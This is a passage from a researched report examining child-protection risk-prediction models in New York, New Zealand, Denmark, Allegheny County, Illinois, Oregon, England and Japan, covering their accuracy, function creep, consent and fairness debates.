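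A risk score in that investigation cannot have caused Kassy's worst experience, because ACS workers came within hours and the model does not run until day 10. Her story is more useful as evidence about the data such models use. At least 70 of the items in another ACS model come from assessments in which caseworkers record a parent's coping, mental health and cognitive ability. That model cannot distinguish what a mother told a caseworker willingly from what she said to make the visits stop.

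A study of about a dozen parents can show that some families don't know about the models, that people sign away privacy under pressure, and that investigations cause distress that an accuracy audit will not detect. It can't show how common any of this is, or whether Black parents fare worse than others, since Washington interviewed only Black parents. It also can't show that a model caused what the parents described. One of the study's questions concerns parents classified as high-risk, but ACS does not tell parents their classifications, and nobody compared these parents with similar parents the model had not flagged.

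### From two models to six

Washington's study also records that ACS went from two models to five. The city's yearly lists of algorithmic tools include two ACS models for 2021 (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*), five for 2023 (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, 2024), four for 2024 (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, 2025) and six for 2025. ACS no longer used one of the five models on the 2023 list for its original purpose.

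| First used | What the model estimates | What ACS uses or used it for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | A new substantiated report after prevention services end | Choosing which end-of-service meetings its own staff would run |
| May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse | Choosing investigations to review |
| September 2021 | A new substantiated report, estimated as services start | Grouping contractors by the risk of the families they serve, to compare them fairly |
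| April 2023 | An application for a homeless shelter | Helping to choose families for 100 housing vouchers |
| May 2023 | No further involvement with ACS | Suggesting investigations to close early; not listed after 2023 |
| July 2024 | The number of open investigations in each borough | Assigning staff |
| January 2025 | A new substantiated report after services end | Finding low-risk families who have been in services a long time |
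| February 2025 | A new substantiated report, estimated about 100 days into services | Choosing which families' planning meetings an ACS specialist will attend |

The clearest example of function creep is the prediction of a new substantiated report, which ACS first used to decide who would run a meeting. According to the list for 2021, the model did not guide decisions about "the readiness to end prevention services". In November 2022 ACS began a pilot that used the same model to identify low-risk families for the contractors serving them, in case the contractors wanted to end services. It stopped the pilot in January 2023, but two years later it was using a similar prediction to find low-risk families for managers studying how long families stay in services. Each step was small, and some may have spared families unwanted visits, but within a year parents could no longer rely on the 2021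 statement.

ACS can reply that it planned much of this, since Weiner and Chor's 2019 slides list case reviews, contractor scorecards and family meetings among the intended uses. According to *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021), a law journal article that opposes the models, ACS promised in 2017 not to score the city's general population of children. That year a state-appointed monitor urged it to share data with the police and the housing authority to build more models. ACS seems to have kept its promise and not followed the monitor's advice, because every family model on the city's lists covers people already in contact with ACS and uses only ACS data.

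It is much less clear whether each new use had its own review. The 2019 slides describe a committee that can approve or reject every advanced model, and an advisory group that reviews selected proposals for ethical problems. Draft guidelines called for ACS to vet each application as well as each model, and to evaluate its success over time. Vetting each application is a good safeguard against function creep, because the same prediction can be harmless in one use and intrusive in another. But ACS has not followed the guideline on evaluation for case reviews, the oldest use still running. Abdurahman objects that the advisory group cannot enforce its views and has no duty to publish them. The slides mention meetings with advocacy groups, but the outside partners they name are universities, a foundation and contractors. None of the city's lists describes a separate review of a new use or any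 consultation with parents about it.

City law requires agencies to report any algorithm they used during a calendar year by the end of the following March, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024). The public might therefore not learn until March 2026 about a use that began in January 2025. The state comptroller found in 2023 that the city had no rules on "the actual use of AI", only a duty to report some of it, according to Vice.

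An outside reviewer might have questioned how ACS used the early-closure model. Only deputy directors could see its recommendations, and ACS deliberately kept caseworkers from knowing that a machine had produced them, to avoid biasing their decisions. This may have prevented automation bias, but a suggestion that seems to come from a deputy director is probably harder to resist than one from a computer. Caseworkers who knew that a recommendation was based on old records could have discounted it, as Allegheny's screeners learned to do.

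### Whether offering help needs less scrutiny

Shruti Pandey, who directs predictive analytics at ACS, told Defector that the models flag high-risk cases "for support", and cited the housing vouchers. There is a reasonable case for lighter scrutiny of the voucher model. An investigator's mistaken visit cannot be undone, but a family the voucher model wrongly ranks high gets a conversation about housing, which it can presumably decline, and the service provider assesses its needs before offering a voucher.

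But the agency offering this help can also take children away. Another mother whom Washington interviewed said ACS gave her a choice of prevention services, the same services under court supervision, or the removal of her child. Kiara Harris, whom Defector interviewed, accepted prevention services partly in the hope of getting diapers. She received frequent unannounced visits to her home and to her daughter's school and doctor. The specialist whom ACS sends to a high-scoring family's planning meeting may offer useful help, but the family may well see the specialist as another official judging them. In 2016 Gladys Carrión, then the head of ACS, said she worried about "widening the net under the guise that we are going to help them".

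With only 100 vouchers, each family the model ranks too high may displace one in greater need, and the displaced family will not know it missed out. The model learns from past shelter applications, so it may underrate a mother who sleeps on relatives' sofas because she is afraid to apply. When a model is used to choose families for inspection, the checks should cover how intrusive the inspections are and which families bear them. For the vouchers, ACS should find out which of the families it did not select later lost their homes, including those who never went to a shelter.

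## New Zealand, Denmark and Pittsburgh's Hello Baby: scoring families nobody has reported

In 2017, New York's child protection agency promised not to score the city's general population of children. New Zealand had by then spent several years considering a similar kind of scoring, and a Danish municipality soon proposed its own version. Allegheny County now scores almost every baby born there. In schemes like these, officials search government records for families who may get into difficulty, without anyone having called a hotline, and then have to decide what to do about them.

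Scoring families nobody has reported changes policy as well as method. Hotline staff must decide what to do about each call with or without a model, so Allegheny's ethics reviewers could argue for whichever method makes the fewest mistakes. When nobody has called, staff have no such decision to make. As with New York's case reviews, accuracy matters more if an agency has a fixed number of home visits to offer, but a more accurate model does not give the government the right to search people's records to decide who gets a visit.

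### New Zealand's model for families on benefits

The New Zealand government raised the idea of predictive risk modelling in a 2011 green paper on vulnerable children and included it in a white paper the next year, according to *Substantiation decision-making and risk prediction in child protection systems*. The government wanted to develop the method carefully and in stages because the white paper considered it promising but untried in child protection, according to *Predictive Modelling*, a government research page on The Hub.

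New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development commissioned a prototype from a University of Auckland team under Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the work on Allegheny's tools. *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012) describes the prototype, which would score a child under two whenever the family started a period on a main welfare benefit or its circumstances on benefit changed. A child could get a new score because the mother's partner had joined her claim. The model estimated the chance that a social worker would record a substantiated finding of abuse or neglect by the child's fifth birthday. The team tried 224 variables, including the parents' own contact with child protection before they were 16, and kept 132.

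The model's AUC was 0.76. By age five, 48 percent of children in the top tenth of scores had a finding, compared with about 2 percent in the bottom tenth. The highest-risk group that the team reported contained 5 percent of all New Zealand children and 37 percent of those who later had a finding. Out of 1,000 children, the model would therefore flag 50, of whom about 20 would have a finding and 30 would not. It would miss another 34 children who would have a finding, including about nine who would never get a score because their families were not on a benefit before the child turned two.

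The developers compared this accuracy with that of mammograms in the general population. The comparison is too favourable to the model. A woman chooses to have a mammogram, and a biopsy can then show whether she has cancer, but no test can show whether a parent will harm a baby three years from now.

The value of the scores also depended on the help that followed. The developers calculated that if a programme cut findings by 10 percent among the riskiest fifth, 27 families would have to take part to prevent one finding. Their more hopeful example was the Nurse Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit low-income first-time mothers at home. Overseas studies had reported a 46 percent reduction from it. At that rate, each finding avoided would cost $48,000. Thirteen years later, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families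 for Prevention Services*, acknowledged that recent versions of the programme had not reproduced its long-term preventive effects.

### The ethics review and the minister's refusal

The developers wanted a full ethical evaluation before anyone used the model, and expected far fewer ethical problems if the help was voluntary. Tim Dare, the philosopher who later co-wrote Allegheny's ethical review, wrote the evaluation, though the 2012 report had already listed him as a member of the project team. Dare (2013), in *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, concluded that the model was ethically justified if the government met 17 recommendations. He recommended that families be free to refuse and that only senior, trained staff see the scores. Their training should stress that flagged parents had done nothing wrong and that most never would.

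Dare also recommended that the databases cover as many New Zealand children as possible, so that the model would miss fewer of them. Wider coverage would have answered the complaint that the state was scoring only the poor, but it would also have extended scoring to the rest of the population.

The ministry then worked on a version for newborns. One proposal was an observational study in which officials would score babies at birth, offer no help based on the scores, and wait two years to see which predictions came true. In 2015 it emerged that the social development minister, Anne Tolley, had refused to allow it, writing on the proposal that these were children, "not lab rats".

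Tolley was probably right to refuse the study. Officials could have tested the predictions on children born a few years earlier, as the Auckland team had done with the 30 percent of its sample that it held back. Live data can differ from research data, as Allegheny's faulty hotline scores showed, but officials could have found that kind of fault in weeks by recalculating a sample of live scores. Watching newborns for two years would have added some evidence, but the ministry would have held a list of babies thought to be in danger and done nothing with it. Still, the babies would have been no worse off than if nobody had scored them, and a ministry that acts on an untested forecast may send help to the wrong families. Tolley's reason for refusing the study also counts just as much against a ministry that has the data and chooses not to look.

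The ministry never put the model into use. In a report on the New Zealand blog Reimagining Social Work, Vaithianathan said the ministry had decided against using the tool as she had intended.

### Poverty, Māori families and the meaning of a finding

Emily Keddell, a social work researcher at the University of Otago, published one of the main critiques in 2015. She argued that the government would be using people's information without their consent, invading their privacy and stigmatising them, without clear evidence that the benefits outweighed these harms. She also thought the model would encourage officials to blame child abuse on defects in particular parents instead of looking at their housing and income. Her objection is especially strong for Māori families, because Māori children are over-represented in the child protection records that such a model learns from. A model that scores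 only families on welfare benefits also leaves out wealthy parents, even those who drink heavily.

Philip Gillingham, whose research in Queensland found that checklists could weaken social workers' expertise, examined what the model was predicting. In a 2016 article he pointed out that "substantiated" does not always mean that someone has hurt a child. Social workers also substantiate cases in which they think a child is at risk, and they may include a victim's siblings, so a model trained on these records learns which families social workers worry about.

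The developers' own figures support him. In their data, 9.4 percent of children had a finding of emotional abuse by age five, and only 1.7 percent had one of physical or sexual abuse. Emotional abuse can do serious damage, but of all the kinds of finding, it depends most on a social worker's judgment.

The developers had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote "maltreatment finding" throughout to remind readers that the outcome was administrative, and they warned that their variables were not necessarily causes. They also planned to extend the model to children outside the benefit system. Later they checked scores against deaths and injuries, and found that both were more common among children with high scores. This shows that the scores measure more than official attention, but not how much of a given family's score reflects danger.

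The team conceded more to its critics in its later choices than in its replies. For Allegheny's newborns, it predicted removal instead of substantiation and left out data that exist only for people on means-tested programmes.

### Denmark: a points system and a tool for referrals

Denmark keeps detailed records on everyone, rich and poor, so a Danish model does not have to start from families on benefits, but population scoring was still not acceptable there. In 2018 Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to combine its records to find children in trouble before anyone reported them. Its plan gave families 3,000 points for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment, and it also counted divorce.

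Parents had given these facts to separate services for separate purposes, and Gladsaxe needed an exemption from data protection rules to combine them. After a public outcry, the national government postponed the law that would have allowed such systems, and the plan stopped. The theft of a municipal computer holding data on about 20,000 residents in late 2018 probably also weakened support for it. The scheme would also have given depressed parents a reason to avoid psychiatrists, since seeing one could add 3,000 points to a family's total.

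Danish researchers developed a narrower tool, Decision Support, which scores a child only after someone has made a referral. This gives it a justification that Gladsaxe lacked, because a caseworker has to assess the referral anyway. The workload is also heavy, with Danish municipalities receiving 120,870 referrals in 2018 in a country with about 1.16 million children.

Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, tested such models on 173,044 referrals from 2016 and 2017. Their best model predicted removal within four months with an AUC of 0.87, or 0.86 if it used only the information caseworkers may legally see. About 18 percent of the highest-scoring tenth of referrals ended in removal. Children with high scores were also more likely to become victims of crime, fall mentally ill or miss school the following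 year, even when the agency had not intervened.

A model with only seven variables reached an AUC of 0.82. Six of the variables counted earlier referrals, services or removals, and the seventh recorded whether the child lived with a parent, so the prediction relied almost entirely on the agency's own history with the family.

Rosholm and colleagues also argue that a model could reduce caseworkers' mistakes. In 15 percent of the referrals where the agency did nothing during the four-month investigation period, it stepped in shortly afterwards. The researchers count these as errors, and more than 60 percent of them had scores in the top fifth. Some probably were errors, but in other cases the family's situation may have worsened after the investigation period. A model trained on the agency's decisions should also be good at predicting its next one.

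An independent audit of Decision Support in the same year was much harsher. Therese Moreau, Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara obtained part of the algorithm through a freedom of information request. They found that it gave inconsistent scores, used an unsuitable stand-in for maltreatment, and had been tested with information it should not have had, a flaw known as information leakage. It also gave children of different ages different scores when their other circumstances were the same. The auditors advised against using such algorithms in child protection at all.

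The 2024 study helps explain the age problem. Age was also the strongest predictor in its best model, because Danish caseworkers remove mostly teenagers and newborn babies. A model that predicts removals accurately will therefore rate a fifteen-year-old above a seven-year-old with the same troubles at home, although Rosholm and colleagues accept that maltreatment may be about as common at either age. They reran their analysis with age neutralised and reached the same conclusions. Moreau and her co-authors audited a different tool, so neither study refutes the other. Danish caseworkers were not using predictive models when the 2024 study appeared.

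### Hello Baby: who is scored and what the county offers

Allegheny County was already thinking about prevention when it chose to score hotline calls rather than every newborn, according to *Hello Baby*, a web page from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS). The county launched the full Hello Baby programme, which scores newborns, in September 2020.

The main argument for Hello Baby concerned children who are never reported to the hotline. From 2009 to 2016, almost 80 percent of the children in Allegheny County who died or nearly died from abuse or neglect were under three, and in about half of the cases nobody had ever reported the family. Erin Dalton, director of the county's Department of Human Services, says in its *Hello Baby Update* (2023) that even perfect decisions about referrals would miss half the chances to protect babies.

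The argument is sound, but the model achieves its aim only in part. In its *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), Allegheny County DHS expected about 40 percent of families in the top tier to already have an active child welfare case when the baby was born. It also reported that the 5 percent of infants with the highest scores accounted for 23 percent of deaths from accidents, violence or maltreatment. That is far more than chance would give, and better than the county could do by selecting teenage mothers or poor families. But about three-quarters of those deaths were among babies with lower scores.

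The Hello Baby model predicts whether a court will remove a child by age three. It uses birth, child protection, homelessness and justice records, and omits race and data from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The county's human services department calls the model's sources universal because anybody could appear in them. But few well-off parents have ever sought a place in a homeless shelter, so the model still indirectly reflects poverty.

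A mother receives information about Hello Baby in hospital and a postcard at home a few weeks later. She then has two weeks to opt out, and can also do so on the website or by phone. If she does nothing, the county scores her baby, usually four to six weeks after the birth.

The support a family is offered depends on its score, according to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, an unofficial retelling of a federal evaluation profile. Families scoring 19 or 20 can have a social worker and a family coach, with help towards rent and child care. A neighbourhood family centre contacts those scoring 17 or 18. All other families can use a phone line, a texting service and the website. At first only families scoring 20 qualified for the top tier, but staff found that those scoring 19 had much the same needs.

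Hospitals and other agencies can also refer families. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, recommended this route in *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (2019), one of two ethics reviews that the county commissioned. He thought that families should not lose access to the best services because they had just moved to the county and had no records there, or because they refused to let the county use their records.

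### How many families accept, and whether it works

By June 2023 the county had counted 30,682 births and flagged 6,218 families, of whom 2,355 had enrolled. Only 325 had enrolled with an intensive provider, although the intensive service is the main reason for having a precise model.

Lery and Benatar's *Hello Baby* (2026) evaluates how the county ran the programme. By 2023, outreach staff were reaching 79 percent of top-tier families. Of the families they reached, 41 percent enrolled, and 36 percent of those went on to use services such as case management. So of every 100 top-tier families, about 32 enrolled and 12 used such services. Lery and Benatar call the implementation robust, and the enrolment rate beat the county's target of 30 percent. Voluntary programmes for families in serious difficulty often lose most of them. Still, the county scores a great many people for each family it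 ends up working with.

Families who did take part say the programme helped them. One mother in the department's update became homeless, and the programme helped with her first rent payment and provided beds for her children. She had a job and her own house within 13 months. The department chose these stories, but they are plausible, and a rent payment is useful to a family whether or not the score was right.

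*Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) compared babies born during the programme with those born earlier. Investigations and substantiated investigations in the first year of life fell by a statistically significant amount. Foster care placements, the outcome closest to what the model predicts, did not change significantly. Huhr and colleagues are confident that the fall is meaningful, but say it would have to last before they could make a stronger causal claim.

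The programme may not have caused the countywide fall in investigations. It began in the first year of the pandemic, while the county was also changing its hotline rules. Relatively few families used the services beyond enrolment, so the programme would have needed either a large effect on those families or a broader effect through the nappies, phone lines and postcards that reached many more. Parents will welcome fewer investigations whatever the cause, but the fall is not direct evidence that fewer babies came to harm.

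The first plan would have produced better evidence of whether the help worked. The county intended to offer the intensive service to 240 high-risk babies a year and leave 110 others with ordinary services as a control group. Veale questioned whether that was proportionate, and noted that a similar worry had helped to shelve the New Zealand project. He suggested comparing families at other hospitals, or letting parents in the control group ask for a separate assessment. But unlike the study that Tolley refused, the county's plan would have offered the service to most of the high-risk families. If there is no money for the other 110, drawing lots is a fair way to choose.

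### What parents agree to

Deborah Daro, the other ethics reviewer, objected to "passive consent", which treats silence as agreement. She considered it acceptable only where the risk to participants is minimal and written permission is impractical. Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) says that passive consent covers only the scoring, "which commits clients to nothing". The county has no institutional review board, the committee that would normally rule on the question.

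The answer treats scoring as trivial, but some parents object to the scoring itself. California's social services department, in a statement quoted in NCCPR's *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022), called scoring a whole population unethical and a violation of families' privacy. NCCPR adds that an opt-in box is as easy to print as an opt-out box. The best argument against opt-in is that the most exhausted and isolated parents are the least likely to return a form, and they may be the ones who would most welcome the help. Nobody knows how many families an opt-in rule would lose, but the county could find out by trying one for a few months at one of its hospitals.

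Parents also need a reliable account of what happens to the score, but the county has given them two conflicting ones. Its 2020 answers to frequently asked questions say that the information the algorithm generates "will not be kept on file". Its response to the reviewers, from about the same time, says that the department will keep the scoring databases permanently for research and validation, in a system that only analysts can use. In both documents, the county promises that child welfare staff will never see the scores, but a parent who read only the first would be misled about what the county holds.

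Deleting the scores would not be a complete safeguard because, as Veale points out, anyone with a copy of the model and the family's records can calculate the score again. He therefore recommended a public pledge, as binding as the law allows, which outsiders could enforce and the county could not quietly amend. The department said in its answers to parents that it committed to this recommendation, but in its formal response it referred the matter to a local task force on public algorithms.

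### What voluntary help does and does not solve

The strongest argument for Hello Baby is that a false alarm does less harm to a family when it leads only to an offer of help, as with New York's housing vouchers. The table applies the published figures to 1,000 children or referrals in each place.

| | New Zealand, all children | Allegheny, all newborns | Denmark, referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Finding of maltreatment by age 5 | Removal by age 3 | Removal within 4 months |
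| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Flagged, outcome occurs | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Flagged, outcome does not occur | 30 | 40 | 82 |
| Missed | 34 | 8 | 16 |

Allegheny's newborn model has an AUC of 0.93, much higher than its hotline tool's, largely because most newborns are easy to recognise as low-risk. Four in five families it puts in the top 5 percent for risk would still keep their child. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that such errors are unlikely to harm families and mainly waste places on the programme.

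Hello Baby's offer of support brings a family closer to people who must report suspected abuse. The county says taking part will "possibly" make a report more likely. Daro worried that a home visitor who knows a family is high-risk will be less forgiving of small problems, and might treat dropping out as a warning sign. The department replied that visitors would not know whether a referral came from the model or from a hospital, that it would train them to tell poverty from maltreatment, and that research had found any such effect to be trivial. Hiding the source of the referral is a weak safeguard, because every family in the top tier is labelled high-need however it got there.

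The county also has to choose between frankness and tact. To avoid insulting new mothers, its outreach workers stress a family's strengths and avoid the language of risk. A leaflet from Allegheny County DHS (2020) does explain that the model estimates the chance of future involvement with child welfare. But a mother who gets a friendly text about baby formula may not connect it with the leaflet, and may accept the offer without knowing that the county has ranked her among the parents most likely to have a child removed. Veale recommended telling families during outreach that they could ask why they had been chosen.

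Offering help to everyone would remove much of the stigma, and the phone line and postcards are cheap ways to do it. But the county cannot afford a social worker for every birth, so it has to choose which families get intensive support. Hospital staff already find many of the same families by talking to them, according to one of the department's outreach workers, though they miss others. Choosing families through conversation has its own biases, but the mother can correct mistakes in person.

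A government that scores families also takes on a duty to those it flags. Dare made the capacity to respond one of his conditions, and the New Zealand study failed because it would have offered families nothing. Hello Baby does offer help, but parents can refuse it, which limits how far the programme can fulfil that duty. Outreach workers make five attempts to reach a new mother. One of the programme's partners, quoted in Lysy's account, said it was hard to decide when to stop, because a family that has not answered for three months is evidently not interested, but the funder wants proof of every possible effort.

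The pressure would be far greater after a death. NCCPR, a committed opponent, imagines a case in which a three-year-old is murdered, the father turns out to have had a high Hello Baby score, and the legislature responds by giving investigators access to all the scores. The county has kept the databases that such a law would need. Only a rule that the department cannot change on its own would give parents much protection, and even that could not bind the state legislature.

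## Illinois, Oregon, England and Japan: tools that were tested or used and then dropped

New Zealand's government and the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe gave up their schemes before staff had acted on any scores. Illinois and Oregon withdrew tools that staff were already using. Researchers in England and a government agency in Japan tested models on old cases and decided against them. Some of these decisions were based on much better evidence than others.

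### Illinois: children marked as near-certain victims

George Sheldon became director of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services in 2015, after a series of child deaths, and promised reforms. One of the main reforms was Rapid Safety Feedback, a program run by two Florida organisations, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, the program searched the department's files and gave children reported to the hotline a score from 1 to 100. The score was supposed to predict death or serious injury within two years, whereas most developers of such tools predict removal from the home.

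Staff received the scores as percentages. One alert gave two children, aged one and four, a 99 percent probability of serious harm or death in the next two years. Gizmodo, summarising the newspaper's count, reports that 4,100 children were scored at 90 percent and 369 at 100 percent. If the percentages had been accurate, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury within two years. The program had not flagged Semaj Crosby or Itachi Boyle, two children under two who died after repeated allegations. Their deaths made the near-certain predictions about other children look absurd, though two cases do not prove that the ranking was useless, because any tool will miss some deaths.

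Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story* says that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, not the chance that the child would die or be severely maltreated. It calls the wording on the department's portal confusing and says the company corrected it. When the outcome is rare, a child can closely match past cases and still have a small chance of the same outcome. In an invented example, nine children who died all had young parents, several earlier reports and drug use at home, but 2,000 other children in the files had the same history and survived. A new child with that history closely matches the children who died, but her chance of dying is 9 in 2,009, or less than half a percent.

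Eckerd also said that only experienced staff trained on the model should use the scores, and that they should review cases with frontline workers, which would have made the program resemble New York's case reviews. In Illinois, the alerts reached people who had to decide what to do about a child with a supposed 99 percent chance of serious harm. Caseworkers could not safely ignore such a figure, but no agency could treat thousands of these alerts as emergencies. Shapiro and Snyder's business-school case study of the decision to end the program describes a system that tied up limited resources and sometimes made it harder to see what was going on.

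Beverly Walker, who took over from Sheldon in 2017, ended the program that December because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". Eckerd stood by its model and blamed errors in the data the department had supplied. Both explanations could be true, but the department could have tested the model before the first alert by running it on children reported a few years earlier and counting how many of those scoring above 90 had died or been badly hurt.

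The way the department bought the program made such a test less likely. Miller (2017) reports in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* that Sheldon had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida. In July 2017 two inspectors general found that he and the department had mismanaged the deal by treating it as a grant when it was a no-bid contract. In a competitive tender, rival bidders and procurement staff would have had reason to ask for proof that the program worked, though this would not have guaranteed a better model.

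The department planned to change how it indexes and links investigations, and considered asking for a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations (Associated Press, 2017). Better links between files would help a caseworker see that three reports concern the same child, with or without a risk score. Keeping unproven allegations is harder to justify to families. They would no longer be given percentage risk scores, but their records might be longer, and a later model could use them.

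The title of a 2018 statistics blog post on the affair, *Flaws in stupid horrible algorithm revealed because it made numerical predictions*, makes a good point. Anyone could see that the prediction of 369 certain victims was wrong. A label such as "high risk" would have misled caseworkers just as much but been harder to refute.

### Oregon: a fairness correction and a replacement nobody compared

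Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS) modelled its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny County's tool. It estimated the risk that a child would enter foster care or be investigated again, and hotline workers saw the score while deciding whether to send a report for investigation. According to Oregon DHS's *Safety Along the Life of a Case*, only 11 trained screeners had access from December 2018 to mid-February, and they helped shape the policy for everyone else.

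Oregon's developers also tried to correct for bias in the historical data, whereas Allegheny had only left race out of its model. Oregon DHS calls this "a proactive statistical approach." Such corrections usually adjust the scores until one chosen kind of error is equally common in each group.

An invented example shows what this correction can and cannot fix. Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white children are reported, and that the agency removes 100 of the Black children and 50 of the white ones. Among the children who stayed at home, the model had flagged 180 of 900 Black children (20 percent) and 95 of 950 white children (10 percent). The developers can raise the cut-off for Black children until both figures are 10 percent, which prevents about 90 false alarms. But if 30 of the 100 removals of Black children were unjustified, the correction still counts flags on those 30 children as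 successes, because it assumes that the removal records are right.

On 19 May 2022 the agency's deputy director told staff by email that they would stop using the tool by the end of June. The email, which the Associated Press obtained, cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities in which families the agency investigates, according to Techdirt's *Oregon State Officials Dump AI Tool Used To Initiate Child Welfare Investigations*. A few weeks earlier the Associated Press had reported the Carnegie Mellon finding that Allegheny's tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. Ron Wyden, a senator for Oregon, had also raised concerns about racial bias. A spokesman gave a different reason, saying that officials had long thought of changing the screening process and that the score could not be used with the new one, according to Tech Newsday's *Oregon Scraps AI Tool Used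 In Child Welfare System* (2022).

Both reasons may have played a part, but each needs different evidence. If the tool was unfair, that should have been visible in Oregon's own figures, and Techdirt saw no evidence that it had singled out minorities. The research on Allegheny was weak evidence about Oregon's tool, because it covered a different model without Oregon's correction and found that staff there narrowed that model's racial gap.

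Oregon replaced its tool with Structured Decision Making, a system of forms that many American agencies already use. Oregon DHS's *SDM Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024), the hotline's manual, shows that the system was still in place two years later. Because the hotline form starts from the allegation, a parent's old jail record is less likely to affect the result. But any racial bias in who gets reported still carries through to the result, and some of Allegheny's screeners tried to allow for that bias.

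The state's public explanation gave no evidence that the new system was fairer. The spokesman argued that it matches what many other jurisdictions do, which makes it familiar and perhaps easier to defend. Oregon has the reports from both periods, so it could still check whether the new system is fairer by comparing how often staff investigated Black, Native American and white children before and after June 2022, and how many of the children whose cases they closed later came to harm. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, though probably not enough to make it worthless. It would have been better to run both systems side by side for a few months before choosing.

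### England: a threshold set before the results

England has no national model. Councils run children's social care, and each decides whether to buy or build its own. Press reports in 2018 named Bristol, Thurrock, Hackney and Newham among the councils developing or using such systems, according to the trade publication Community Care. Hackney, in east London, had worked with the company Xantura on a system that combined council records to find families who might need help. The council dropped the system in 2019, saying that the data was too uneven in quality to produce insights useful enough to justify more money. Michael Sanders, then head of the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care, wrote in *We need to talk about machine learning* that he believed around ten councils were using machine learning to identify risky cases.

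To test whether such models could work, his centre built them with four councils and tried to predict eight outcomes, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services*. Each prediction was about whether a case would later escalate, starting from a point when a social worker would be deciding whether and how far to intervene.

Before seeing the results, the researchers set the threshold for success at an average precision of 0.65. Precision is the share of flagged children for whom the predicted event happens. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each child whose case escalated, counting down from the top of the model's ranking. If two of five children's cases escalate and the model ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1 out of 1 and then 2 out of 4, so the average is 0.75. Unlike AUC, average precision falls sharply when a model flags many children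 for a rare event, as the Latin American model in the first section did.

No model reached 0.65. On average, the models missed four out of every five children whose cases escalated, and six in ten of their flags were false alarms. If 100 out of 1,000 children had cases that escalated, the models would flag 50 children, 20 correctly and 30 wrongly, and miss 80 of the 100. The Rights for Children campaign page *Bad decisions* describes the false alarms as three in five of all the children who needed no help, which would mean far more children wrongly flagged. The researchers worried most about the misses, because a social worker might drop a valid concern when the model did not flag the child.

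Adding text from social workers' reports and assessments did not improve the predictions. Just over half of the models might have improved with more cases, but adding older data was unlikely to help. The researchers could not tell whether the models were biased, which is one of the main ethical questions about these tools.

The English threshold was fairly low for a tool that might influence a decision about a child, but it may not be the right one. Colorado's model gave children with its highest score a 48 percent chance of removal, so it would almost certainly have failed the English test. Yet the Colorado trial found fewer worrying hospital visits when staff could see the score. A model can be wrong about most of the children it flags and still prompt staff to ask a useful question. The English study did not show scores to social workers or measure how often they misjudge the same cases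 without a model.

The study's strength is that the researchers committed to a standard and published the models' failure to meet it, without using the models in any family's case. They left open whether machine learning might work in some other form. In Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*, Sanders said that anyone who claims these tools work should publish how well theirs performs.

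What Works had also commissioned an ethics review, which David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, wrote with colleagues, including researchers from Oxford University's Rees Centre. *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* examines the conditions under which using machine learning would be justifiable and where those conditions may fail. Its recommendations include national rules for responsible design and use, consent from families, and models that identify a family's strengths as well as its problems.

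Leslie and colleagues put more weight than Allegheny's reviewers did on whether the people affected had agreed to the method. The foreword to the review (What Works for Children's Social Care, 2020) treats effectiveness and ethics as two parts of one question. This seems right, since a model can be unacceptable because it doesn't work or because it is imposed on people. The test results, published later in 2020, gave a fairly clear answer about effectiveness for the models tested. Commissioning both studies was also a better arrangement than Allegheny's, where the ethics reviewers belonged to the team that had won the contract.

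By 2026 the discussion in England had moved to AI in general. The government supports councils in using AI and other digital technology in children's social care. Baljinder Bath, a family law barrister, evaluates this approach in *Predictive AI in children's social care*, whose subtitle calls for a pause. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (July 2026) reports on a national survey that asked councils whether their children's services use AI for any task, which tools they use, and whether they have a strategy and guidance for staff. It also covers barriers to sharing data and the inconsistent recording of identifiers such as the NHS number, which models need to link one child's records. Hackney had given poor data as its reason for dropping its tool seven years earlier.

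A survey can show how common AI is, but a tool that types up meetings needs very different safeguards from one that ranks families by risk. A public list of each council's predictive models and their uses, like New York City's, would be more useful to parents.

### Japan: a death in Mie and a national tool that did not pass

In Japan, child consultation centres handle reports of abuse and can take a child from home into "temporary protection", normally for up to two months. Mie Prefecture began using an AI system in all its centres in July 2020. The system, from the company AiCAN, compares a new report with past cases and shows what share of similar cases led to temporary protection.

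In February 2022 a nursery reported bruises on both cheeks and both ears of a girl who was almost three. Staff spoke to her mother and decided to leave the girl at home. The system put the protection rate at 39 percent. The girl died in May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother a month later. Many reports gave the impression that she had died because staff trusted the low figure.

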